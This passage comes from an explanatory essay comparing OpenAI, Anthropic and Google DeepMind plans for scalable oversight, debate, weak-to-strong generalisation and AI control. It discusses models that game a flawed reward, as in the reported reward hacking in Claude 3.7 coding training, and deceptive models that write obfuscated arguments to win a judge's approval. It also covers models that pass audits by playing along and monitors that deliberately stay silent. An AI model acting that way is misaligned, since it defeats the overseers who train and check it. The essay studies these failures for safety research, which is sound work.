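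This is the closest OpenAI's documents of the period come to an answer, and it works well against a bare assertion. An obfuscated argument, however, has no step that the helper could point to as unsupported. Reviewers could apply Leike's rule strictly and reject every argument too long to check in full, including the sound ones. The modest goal matters here, because a firm selling the payments software could hardly discard everything that took a long argument to justify. Strict rejection would make the plan safe from obfuscation, but the plan's value would then depend on how much good alignment research can be justified briefly, which nobody had measured.

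The validation methods of 2023 wouldn't close this gap, because they are designed to detect a model that intends harm. A well-meaning automated researcher could make a mistake in a proposal for training its successor, and a search of its internal computations would find nothing suspicious. Stress tests with deliberately misaligned models have a related limit, since the developers introduced the misalignment and know what to look for.

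### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Leike conceded that recursive reward modelling won't work well on tasks that are as hard to evaluate as to perform. He therefore spent much of his post arguing that evaluation is usually easier. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they couldn't play well, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers can judge work in much less time than it takes to do.

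His most relevant example was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write. Four reviews of three hours each take twelve hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

Mowshowitz thought 77% agreement was "actually pretty terrible". If two committees disagree about a paper, one of them must be wrong, so a disagreement rate of 23% implies that at least 11.5% of the decisions were mistaken. His own figure of one in eight was slightly too high. Chance also accounts for much of the agreement, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Mowshowitz also rejected the comparison of hours, because most of the time spent on a paper goes into running experiments and writing them up. He thought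 the fair comparison was between having the good idea and recognising it.

His more important objection was that if evaluation is easy 99% of the time, a deceptive system will do its damage in the remaining 1%. Leike himself listed several such exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a back door in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will miss it. When code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

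In the comments under Bensinger's post, Leike narrowed the disagreement by separating two claims and defending only the weaker one. The stronger claim, which he thought unlikely to be true, is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones without help, or at least never accept a bad one. The weaker claim is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He also said that accepting a bad proposal matters far more than rejecting a good one, because more computing power can always produce further proposals.

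That seems right, and it makes the NeurIPS figures largely irrelevant. They show how often reviewers agree about papers whose authors mostly meant well. OpenAI needed to know how often assisted reviewers would approve bad work that a capable system had optimised to look good. The critique experiment, which used misleading summaries of short texts, was the closest anyone there had come to measuring this.

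How easily people can check an automated researcher's work may also depend on the kind of research. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that progress in interpretability seems easier to check than progress in corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Many problems with corrigibility are likely to appear only once systems are already dangerous. Leike likewise expected less from AI help with philosophy, where he could imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that was very persuasive and very hard to refute. An automated researcher might therefore speed up research where mistakes are easy to see, but help little with the rest.

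### Weak-to-strong generalisation as a hedge

The announcement had paired scalable oversight with research on generalisation, in case people could not supervise everything even with help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reported the team's main result on generalisation. It took the supervisor's judgements as they were, rather than trying to improve them as debate does, and tested whether a strong model trained on them could do better than its supervisor.

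People can't yet supervise a superhuman model, so Burns and colleagues let a small model stand in for the human. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

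(strong model on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model on correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model scored 60%, the strong model 90% with correct labels and 75% with weak ones, the share recovered would be half.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when a model at roughly the level of GPT-2 supervised it, and nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the training objective that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions. The researchers hope that a strong model can already recognize good work, and that the weak labels only need to convey which task is wanted.

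The results were much worse on the task that mattered most for OpenAI's plan, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does. Burns and colleagues said that none of their methods worked consistently in all settings and called them proofs of concept that they would not recommend using in practice.

They also named two ways in which the real problem could be harder than their version of it. GPT-4 had probably not learned to imitate the mistakes of a small language model, but a superhuman model will have been trained on a great deal of text about people and may easily reproduce their mistakes. GPT-4's training data also included plenty of human-level work, whereas nobody can provide examples of superhuman work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later found theoretical limits as well. Its bounds on the strong model's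 errors imply that the weak supervisor must itself be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training on the supervisor's labels makes the strong model copy the supervisor's mistakes.

Weak-to-strong training is attractive as a hedge against the failure of debate because it doesn't require anyone to locate a flaw or put it into words. If a model recognises bad code but can't say why, debate is of little use, but weak-to-strong training might still bring out the right verdict. It would be hard to confirm that the verdict was right, though. Burns and colleagues could calculate the share recovered because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have on tasks beyond human judgement. Leike had warned a year earlier that relying mainly on generalisation, without evaluating what the systems do, amounts to "flying blind". He wanted to use generalisation to make evaluation easier,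 with people still able to check any given judgement by breaking it down. Weak-to-strong training also doesn't help with a flaw that the strong model itself doesn't recognise.

### Critics for code, and the end of the team

OpenAI's work on critiques meanwhile moved from summaries to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to point out problems in code that other models had written. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as "flawless". Most of that data did not involve code, although the critics had been trained on code.

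The "flawless" data is the most revealing part because OpenAI found in its own oversight signal the same mistake that the hypothetical hurried reviewer in section 1 made in approving the payments software. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead people into new mistakes. A person working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

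These were good results for the models of 2024, but they covered only critique. The model being criticised never replied, and the experiments counted only errors that somebody could point to. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had shown that AI help improves human evaluation of summaries and code, but it had not published a test of whether such help still works on long arguments with hidden flaws.

Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team that month, before it could run an automated alignment researcher. The team was less than a year into its four-year programme, and OpenAI's paper on code critics came out a few weeks later. Leike went to Anthropic to lead a team with much the same agenda, including scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and aligning an automated alignment researcher.

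## Anthropic, 2023–2025: debate as one item in a range of research directions

Anthropic, which Leike joined in 2024, had decided not to rely on a single route to alignment. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback with a model's own feedback based on written principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough focused work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic did not claim to know which scenario was true. It wanted a portfolio of research that would help most in the intermediate scenario and would justify raising the alarm in the pessimistic one.

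Debate was a small part of this portfolio. Anthropic listed "versions of AI-AI debate" as one of five kinds of scalable oversight it was researching, alongside extensions of Constitutional AI and evaluations written by models. Jared Kaplan's *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), which summarised the same portfolio for the US Senate that December, covers scalable oversight but does not mention debate.

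Anthropic ranked scalable oversight as a whole higher, and thought it might be the most promising way to train systems that exceed human abilities and remain safe. But it said nearly the same about process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for following steps that people understand rather than for reaching the right result. It also called interpretability its best bet if alignment turned out to be fairly hard.

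Anthropic also saw interpretability as a way to validate whether models were aligned. If the work on oversight and process-oriented learning went well, Anthropic expected its models to pass even very hard tests. A model might pass because it was aligned or because it was playing along, and Anthropic thought telling the two apart would be "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible without it. Success with debate would therefore have made this validation more important.

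### A judge who can decline to decide

At least one team made debate the priority in its work on scalable oversight. Sam Bowman, who worked on debate with colleagues at Anthropic and New York University, called it "our primary scalable-oversight agenda" in the slides for a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023).

In this agenda, the judge reads a free-form dialogue and weighs the whole argument, rather than following one path down to a single disputed step as in the 2018 design. The judge can leave the question undecided if neither side makes a complete case. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, quotes a draft of the agenda that calls such outcomes "graceful failures" and offers them as a way to mitigate the obfuscated arguments problem.

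In the 1,000-step argument that the payments software never pays a refund twice, a judge who has checked only 30 steps should answer fifty-fifty. The debaters' reward depends on the judge's confidence, so Alice gains nothing by hiding a false step among the other 999. But an honest debater with 1,000 true steps also gains nothing unless the judge checks them all. The rule guards against obfuscation by requiring the judge to read the full justification before settling a question, whereas the 2018 theorem was attractive because the judge didn't have to.

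Bowman wanted confident verdicts to be trustworthy, even if many debates ended without one. If the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, he said, "we're stuck". He noted that the original proposal did aim at such cases.

An audience member asked what would happen if both AI systems were confidently wrong because both lacked the right theory. Bowman replied that here the method crucially relied on "the human to check everything". He expected a successful debate to come close to a proof, which would make reliable debates long and expensive. This directly addresses the unlocatable flaw, but only if the judge is able to assess every step and makes no mistakes. Although judges in the debates between people at New York University could remain uncertain, they confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

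Radhakrishnan's first experiments with Claude 2 did not test the rule because, for simplicity, the judge always had to pick one of two answers. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training, though *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) counts this work among earlier attempts that showed no significant increase. Even the people working hardest on debate at Anthropic were not proposing it as a central guarantee. In a reply under the update, the team said that abstaining might not be necessary because it viewed debate mainly as a protocol for "low-stakes alignment", where average performance matters and no single mistake is a disaster.

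### Bowman's checklist

*The Checklist* (2024) gives Bowman's own view of what Anthropic needed to achieve. He warned that nothing in it was a firm commitment by the company and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

Much of the essay concerns the first AI systems able to replace people in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research. Developers will need to get useful work out of these systems even where they are somewhat better than human experts. Bowman called scalable oversight the "central pillar" of that effort, especially oversight for training trustworthy agents on complex, open-ended tasks, but he did not mention debate. The main difficulties he saw were reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success), the limits of human attention and, to a lesser extent, models that scheme.

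Leike had taken comfort in thinking that an automated researcher only has to be useful to the people who run it. Bowman considered a similar fallback, a research assistant that Anthropic would use only in-house under heavy expert monitoring. He thought this would leave the company in "a very delicate situation" and wanted methods that would also work for products. That requirement makes it harder to deal with obfuscation by rejecting everything too long to check.

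Bowman could tolerate some failures of oversight because he wanted other safeguards around the model, including automated monitoring, human spot-checks and tests by experts trying to defeat the safeguards. These had to prevent serious harm even from a model that was trying to cause it. But he thought developers would need to have "fully, perfectly solved" either alignment or a related problem such as corrigibility by the time systems became substantially superhuman. He expected human-level automated researchers to do much of this work. As in OpenAI's plan, people would have to judge the automated researchers' arguments about how to align their successors.

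Bowman looked to interpretability for the strongest evidence in a safety case. Two months later, Roger Grosse sketched three partial safety cases for Anthropic, summarised in *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* (2024). One relied on interpretability, one on control and one on an analysis of the model's incentives. Grosse said none fully succeeded.

### A tasting menu

In January 2025, Anthropic published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. Members of its Alignment Science team each described problems they considered important, and the company sorted these into categories. Anthropic called the list "a tasting menu" for outside researchers. It included many topics that the company wanted others to study because it lacked the capacity to do so itself, and it was neither comprehensive nor a list of Anthropic's own projects.

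A topic's place in the list of research directions is weak evidence of how much Anthropic relied on it. Debate appears twice, both times under scalable oversight, one of several categories. The others include evaluating models, understanding their cognition, defending them against attacks, and AI control, which means surrounding a model with safeguards that would hold even if it tried to cause a catastrophe.

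### True reward and apparent reward

Anthropic describes the oversight problem as a gap between two rewards. The true reward, R*, scores an answer by whether it is actually good. Developers often can't compute R*, so they train the model M on a proxy R, such as whether a human reviewer approves. If R's mistakes are only random, more data can average them out. The most difficult cases arise when R's mistakes are systematic and M is capable enough to learn what they are. Anthropic compares M to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write answers that earn high marks even when the student knows they are wrong. The aim is to use M's own abilities to build a proxy R' that is closer to R*.

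Suppose the payments firm's reviewer catches ordinary bugs but never considers two refund requests arriving at once. The model can write refund code with a lock that prevents double payment, but the lock makes the code harder to get right, so 20% of the programs contain an ordinary bug. Without the lock, only 5% do, but every program pays twice when two requests arrive together. Suppose also that a debate reveals the missing lock to the reviewer in 60% of cases and never leads the reviewer to reject good code.

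| How the model writes the code | Reviewer approves (R) | Code is correct (R*) | Reviewer approves after a debate (R') |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lock | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Without the lock | 95% | 0% | 38% |

Training on R teaches the model to leave out the lock. The approval rate climbs from 80% to 95% while the share of correct programs falls from 80% to zero, so the firm appears to be making progress. Training on R' teaches the model to keep the lock, even though the reviewer still approves 38% of the programs without one. In this example, debate only has to expose the missing lock about 16% of the time for honest work to earn a higher reward. An improved proxy can therefore be quite inaccurate and still push training in the right direction.

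### A testbed with planted mistakes

To test whether a method brings the signal closer to R*, researchers need tasks where they know R*. Anthropic suggests starting with a correct signal and damaging it on purpose. For refund code, the experiment could go as follows.

1. Researchers collect programming tasks with tests thorough enough to serve as R*. They then remove every test that sends two requests at once. The remaining tests are R, which is wrong about only one type of bug.
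2. They make sure that M understands the mistake, for example by stating in its system prompt (its standing instructions) that the grader never sends simultaneous requests.
3. They train one copy of M on R alone. They train other copies after applying an oversight technique, such as adding debate to R, or using only the examples on which they are very confident that R is correct.
4. They run the full set of tests on the code that each copy writes.

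Debate has helped if the copy trained with debate keeps the lock and the copy trained on R alone leaves it out. The second step lets a current model stand in for a future one that could find the grader's weaknesses on its own.

The gap between R and R* also appears without planted mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model trained on an AI judge's rewards for mathematics kept earning higher rewards while its true accuracy peaked and then fell. Debate reduced this problem.

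Like OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, the testbed works only on tasks with known answers. The researchers also plant mistakes that they can describe and the model can understand, so a debater trying to expose one has something specific to look for.

### Errors that nobody knows about

In the recommendations, Anthropic discusses debate most fully under "recursive oversight", where AI assistants trained on an imperfect signal help to produce a better one. It groups debate with prover-verifier games, which also set AI systems against each other. Anthropic hopes that each such game has a single equilibrium, in which the competing systems "perform as well as they can".

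An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If Bob reliably exposes a missing lock, Alice does better by defending correct code, so lying is not an equilibrium. If he has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the false step in her argument, she wins 99.9% of the time by lying and has almost no reason to stop. Even if the hope came true, both debaters could do as well as they can and still miss a flaw, and the judge would then approve a false claim.

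Anthropic also hopes to repeat the process, using R' to produce R'' and so on. This should help with flaws that better assistants can find, but a type of flaw that no assistant finds would remain.

The recommendations do not mention obfuscated arguments. The word "obfuscate" occurs once, where Anthropic considers a model that might disguise insecure code to get it past a monitor, but that is deliberate concealment, which is a different problem. Anthropic already knew about obfuscated arguments, since Bowman's slides had cited Barnes's 2020 post on them. A list of research topics can also leave out a problem without making any false claim about safety. By contrast, the safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) explicitly requires a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

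Anthropic's notation can describe an unlocatable flaw. When the judge approves Alice's false argument, R is high and R* is low. But in all of Anthropic's examples, the model knows about the error. The student knows that the answers are flawed, the model gives an answer that differs from its best guess, and the researchers tell M what the grader gets wrong. In each case, better oversight could bring out information that the model has and the overseer lacks. With an unlocatable flaw, the model doesn't know where the error is. If debate exposed the missing lock in only one case in 1,000, the reviewer would still approve 94.9% of the programs without the lock, and training would still favour leaving it out.

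A model can, however, understand a judge's weakness without being able to locate a particular flaw. It might learn that the judge accepts long arguments in which nobody has found a mistake, and write more of them. Researchers could build a version of the testbed for this by multiplying two very large prime numbers. They would know the factors of the result, but neither debater would have a practical way to find them. The researchers would then have R*, while the debaters would face a flaw they could not locate. Anthropic does not suggest such an experiment, but its framework would allow one.

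Anthropic remarks that oversight may become noisier on problems where experts disagree about the answer, even though a correct one exists. This is the closest it comes to discussing errors nobody can find. It then discusses systematic errors that a model can exploit, which it considers the most challenging case.

### Relying less on the judge

Anthropic also suggests ways to proceed when nobody can make the judge's signal accurate enough. One is to train on the weak signal anyway and hope for weak-to-strong generalisation, which OpenAI had tested. Another is easy-to-hard generalisation, in which developers train only on tasks easy enough for people to label correctly and hope that the model also does well on hard ones. The payments firm might train a model on twenty-line functions that engineers have fully checked, and then ask it to rewrite the whole system.

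Training on easy examples never rewards the model for fooling a judge, so the model has no incentive to produce obfuscated arguments. Anthropic thinks the approach could be especially useful where the signal on hard tasks is systematically wrong. But easy examples may leave out what makes the hard task hard. For example, a double refund can result from how several functions interact, even if each is correct by itself. Researchers can measure easy-to-hard generalisation in mathematics because they have the answers to difficult problems. On tasks beyond human judgement, developers would have no answers to check against and would have to trust that the pattern continued. Anthropic lists as an open question how to weigh good labels on unrepresentative tasks against poor labels on representative ones.

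Another approach is to check whether the model believes its own answer. Anthropic hopes that honest answers share some identifiable structure, which would let developers use the model's own knowledge to recognise them without knowing the right answer themselves. Several groups have looked for internal representations of truth in language models. A firm could train a detector on statements its engineers know to be true or false, then apply it when the model says that the payments software never pays twice.

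This could help with some obfuscated arguments that defeat debate. Suppose that a model defends a conclusion it knows to be false with 1,000 steps, and it knows that exactly one step is wrong but not which one. It should be 99.9% confident in each step, so checking the steps one by one with a detector would reveal almost nothing suspicious. But the same detector could show that the model doesn't believe the conclusion, without anyone having to locate the flaw. In the cryptographic example from section 2, a model that has run the fast test knows that the number is not prime, even though it can't find a factor.

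The detector would not help if the model believed the false conclusion. It might also learn to recognise what people generally believe instead of what the model believes, and developers would find it hard to tell the difference on questions that people can't answer. Anthropic particularly wants research on models that have learned to give untruthful answers, since a detector would have to work on those models.

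Research on model cognition examines why a model gives an answer, such as whether it thinks the answer is correct or thinks the user believes it. Anthropic suggests training models to describe their internal states. In a board game, for example, researchers could ask a model for its plan and check the answer against its later moves. Anthropic also suggests monitoring activations, the internal values a network computes as it works, to detect when a model is writing insecure code. Both approaches may uncover information that a model has and doesn't report, but neither can reveal a flaw the model has missed.

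### Many imperfect checks

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, proposes using this range of methods to align early human-level AI systems. Developers would train a model with human and AI feedback and "present-day forms of scalable oversight", then audit it with many largely independent methods. If an audit found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again. They would continue to monitor the model after release.

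The essay gives an example of an audit that found a gap between R and R*. Tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed signs of reward hacking on coding tasks. Anthropic partly corrected the problem by adjusting the training.

Here scalable oversight is one part of training, and the audits are meant to catch its failures. The essay acknowledges that this approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. It also warns that repeated training attempts could select for a model that evades the audits. The approach may also stop working once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning, when the problems that motivate scalable oversight "start to bite". Anthropic hopes to have automated researchers to help by then.

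If six independent checks each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time, all six would miss it only about once in 1,400 attempts. The checks depend on the model having something to detect, such as a hidden goal or a concealed belief, so even if they caught every misaligned model, they could miss an honest mistake that nobody can locate.

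## Google DeepMind, April 2025: debate as the main focus of the first line of defence

Google DeepMind also wants many checks around its models, but it has said more clearly than Anthropic which form of oversight it backs. In its April 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues chose debate. The plan is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they illustrate with a system at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

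*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers only harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and it sorts their causes into four groups. In misuse, a person tells the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the system does harm without knowing it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

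The plan deals only with misuse and misalignment, and debate belongs to the part on misalignment. It is misalignment if a model writes payments software that it knows will pay refunds twice. If the model hasn't noticed the problem, it counts as a mistake, which Shah and colleagues leave to ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system and releasing it in stages.

### Two lines of defence

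The first line of defence is to train a model that isn't misaligned. Amplified oversight produces accurate judgements of the model's work, which developers use to guide its behaviour through rewards or richer feedback, such as written critiques. In robust training, they then look for situations in which the model might still behave badly and train it on those. Samuel Albanie, one of the plan's authors, summarised the approach in an interview with Filan, *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, as getting really good labels, using them to train the model, and making sure that it generalises well.

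The second line of defence is meant to prevent severe harm if the model turns out misaligned anyway. Developers treat the model like an employee who may be trying to sabotage the company. They restrict its access, keep logs, run it in an isolated environment and monitor what it does. They can be stricter with a model than with a person because a model's job is usually narrower. For example, a coding agent might be able to read the whole internet but write to only a short list of approved sites.

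Shah and colleagues write that amplified oversight and robust training "could be a sufficient solution in principle", but they expect some holes in practice. So by their account, even a successful debate programme would not remove the need for the second line of defence.

Shah and colleagues' assumptions about the future explain much of this design. They find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that fit into current training and that a company could adopt at short notice. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. They also assume that capabilities will improve without large jumps as computing power and research effort grow. The methods then only have to work for the next few steps up in capability, and developers can test and revise them along the way. Like Leike and Christiano, they therefore don't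 need debate to scale indefinitely. But the steps could come very quickly if AI systems take over much of the research.

### What counts as good enough feedback

Shah and colleagues start from an ideal they call informed oversight, in which overseers know everything the AI system knew when it produced its outputs and endorse only outputs that deserve it. Such overseers could rule out misalignment. Amplified oversight pursues the same ideal for a single input and the resulting output. It aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood every reason behind the output and could think about their verdict without limit.

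This definition sets a target without specifying a method. The paper's main example is a system that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that such a contract does what the client wanted, so labelling just one would be prohibitively expensive. But a second system, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly judge whether those lines defeat the client's purpose.

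The example works best when the contract is bad, because a few lines can be enough to prove that it has a flaw. If the critic finds nothing serious, the lawyer has no such proof that the contract is sound and has to infer that there was nothing to find. The reliability of that inference depends on how good the critic is at finding flaws.

Debate is supposed to bring out the system's reasons because the opponent is a copy of the same model. If the first copy gives an answer that isn't the best it knows, the second can point this out and win. Debate helps less with reasons that a model can't put into words, a limit described in section 2. Shah and colleagues say that amplified oversight should account for these reasons too, so debate alone probably can't meet their definition.

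Unlimited reflection is also hard to imitate. People who rate AI outputs get tired and may prefer longer answers or answers that agree with their views. Splitting a hard question into easy ones doesn't remove these biases if people are biased about easy questions too. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling the biases and correcting for them if they matter in practice.

The definition also omits goal misgeneralisation, which can occur even when every verdict in training is correct. It covers only specification gaming, one output at a time. The plan addresses goal misgeneralisation through robust training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail, prioritise cases where it is uncertain, and continue training after release. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether this search ever produces a robust model or only fixes the weaknesses that are easiest to find.

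### Why debate

Shah and colleagues also describe critique, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, but they plan to focus "most heavily on debate" for two reasons. They find its theoretical properties compelling, and these properties let researchers study parts of the problem before superhuman systems exist. Language models can also now argue well enough for researchers to test how debate works in practice.

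Google DeepMind mainly compares debate with weak-to-strong generalisation, which accepts a flawed signal and tries to get good behaviour from it anyway. It is more hopeful about improving the signal through debate than about understanding and controlling generalisation well enough to rely on it. This is currently because of its beliefs about debate's theoretical properties.

Debate is a reasonable research bet because it has a theory behind it, which gives researchers something to prove or refute. It improves the examples from which a model generalises, but the plan still depends on that generalisation. Developers can use debate to judge only a small fraction of what a model will ever do, so they have to hope that good behaviour on those cases carries over to the rest.

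In the terms of section 1, debate is the main research focus within amplified oversight, which is one layer of the plan. If debate failed, Google DeepMind would lose the method it considers most promising for producing good labels, and robust training would spread bad labels more widely. Access restrictions would still work, as would any monitors that don't depend on the same judgements. Shah and colleagues say debate can't work unless an honest debater can efficiently counter arguments made in bad faith, and they list obfuscated arguments among the unsolved problems.

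Google DeepMind calls its plan most similar to Anthropic's 2023 plan, with significantly more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. That seems fair, although Google DeepMind also ranks debate much higher than Anthropic did. It contrasts its plan with OpenAI's 2022 plan, which was built around automating alignment research. Google DeepMind sees automation as a way to speed up that research, not as its primary aim. The difference matters for debate because OpenAI needed oversight good enough to check an automated researcher's proposals, while Google DeepMind wants oversight for whatever its most capable models are asked to do.

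### Passing an expensive verdict down

Albanie told Filan that amplified oversight, even if it works, is likely to be "extraordinarily expensive". Suppose the payments firm's coding agent proposes 100,000 changes a month and each debate before a human judge costs $50. Debating every change would cost $5 million a month. If a small model first checks each change for one cent and sends only the most doubtful 1% to a debate, the total falls to $51,000.

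Shah and colleagues plan to use smaller AI judges in roughly this way, both to reward models in training and to monitor them in use. This approach depends on the small model flagging cases that are too hard for it. If it confidently approves a change that contains the double refund, no debate takes place. The small judges therefore need well-calibrated uncertainty, which language models don't reliably have.

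A judge that uses little compute can refer uncertain cases for further review, but amplified oversight has to decide the cases it receives. If developers train these judges to agree with the outcomes of debates, the judges will also learn any errors in those outcomes.

Developers also need a reason to trust an AI judge. Shah and colleagues suggest using the previous generation, which the developers have already aligned, to judge the next. One reader objected that no existing model is fully aligned, and expected each generation to be at most as well aligned as its judge. A co-author replied that each generation could be better or worse aligned than its judge, because a more powerful model is also better at finding inputs on which its successor would misbehave.

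The same reader asked how debate could make an agent safe, since an agent takes a series of actions instead of handing over a finished piece of work. The reader wanted to know whether developers would stop the agent every few minutes to hold a debate about what it was doing, with a person as judge. The author answered that the debate can happen after the agent has acted, and that once a system is in use, debates would serve as audits.

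This answer works well for training. Developers can let an agent work through a whole task in an isolated environment, treat everything it did as one long output, and reward it according to the result of the debate. The debaters can pick out the few actions that mattered from among thousands. Once the agent runs on a live payments system, however, an audit the next morning may show that it paid 10,000 refunds twice, when the money is already gone. Permissions and fast monitors have to prevent such errors, so the objection does show that debate alone can do little when an agent's actions are hard to reverse.

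### Interpretability and the four safety cases

Interpretability has a smaller role in this plan than in Anthropic's. Shah and colleagues call it an enabler, meaning research that could strengthen several other defences. It might reveal a misaligned model that passes every behavioural test, or show whether a model's explanation matches the reasoning that produced its answer. It could also help debate by giving the judge information about the debaters' internal reasoning. But in April 2025 Shah and colleagues considered the field too young to have enabled any of these uses, and said it still needed basic science.

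Filan asked why a field that had not yet produced any safety-critical application deserved more work. Albanie called it a slightly risky bet with a very large benefit if it succeeds, and said it wasn't clear to him that researchers had reached the limits of what more effort could achieve. He added that the team also chooses its direction partly by what its researchers think is promising.

The plan ends with assurance, the evidence that a particular system is safe enough. Shah and colleagues outline four kinds of safety case for misalignment. They don't say which of these debate would support, but its possible role follows from what each case has to show.

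| Safety case | What developers would argue | What debate could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried | Nothing directly, since the evidence comes from tests of capability |
| Supervision, or control | If the system produced harmful outputs, developers would notice and prevent the harm | Verdicts on cases that cheaper monitors find suspicious |
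| Incentives | Training rewarded the intended goal, so the system should be pursuing it | The training signal itself |
| Understanding | Analysis of the finished model certifies that its outputs are safe | Little, since this depends on advances in interpretability |

An incentives case would rely most on debate. Developers would have to show that debate rewarded the right behaviour and that the model didn't learn some other goal that happened to earn the same rewards. Shah and colleagues consider the second a significant challenge because it is unclear how to show that training covered enough of the situations the system will encounter.

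A supervision case relies less on debate, and a company could make one without it. The monitors have to catch harmful outputs often enough, which developers can test by training or prompting a model to cause harm and checking whether the monitors catch it. The argument also has to remain valid if a monitor is misaligned and deliberately stays silent.

In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought that an inability case was appropriate for the models of the time but might soon stop applying, and that the understanding case was still far off. So debate would matter most in the safety cases that developers would need next.

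### The evidence when Google DeepMind chose debate

Most debate experiments before 2025 used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could read the text, but the judge saw only the short quotations they chose. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two studies of this kind. People played every role, and the debates lasted one or two turns. Debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either study.

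Michael and colleagues got better results with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. Half the time, the adviser had to defend the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces many of the judges' mistakes in those consultations to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can correct this by quoting the omitted passage. But debate helped only when the debaters were strong humans, and not when GPT-4 replaced them.

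Khan and colleagues got language models to debate successfully a year later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used the same hidden-text task, with weaker models and people as judges, and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to Carro and colleagues, making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. This was encouraging because training debaters to win will make them more persuasive, whether or not developers want that.

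The results were weaker when the judge could see all the information. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images, and found that debate in this setting did not significantly beat asking the weak judge the question directly. In another 2024 study, by David Rein, people with no coding experience judged debates about code, and the results were mostly negative.

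These experiments mostly tested debate between models that were already trained, whereas the plan is to train models through debate. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The debaters argued against copies of themselves and learned to produce the arguments a judge model preferred. The training raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%, again on QuALITY.

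This was weak support for making debate the main focus. Shah and colleagues report the negative results themselves, and they base their choice more on the theory behind debate than on its experimental results.

### Why hidden information is a poor test

Researchers can make the debaters better informed than the judge by hiding a text from the judge. They then know exactly what the judge is missing and can check whether the debate supplied it.

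But hiding information from the judge doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning. Suppose the payments firm hides the code from a skilled engineer and lets two debaters quote from it. One quotes the lines that check the balance before locking the record, and the engineer sees the problem at once. Now suppose the judge has all the code but can't follow what happens when two requests arrive together. Quoting the same lines doesn't help, because the judge could already see them and didn't understand them. People supervising a superhuman system would often be in the second judge's position, and the system might also be much more persuasive than they are.

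Khan and colleagues' results fit this worry. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than checking it better.

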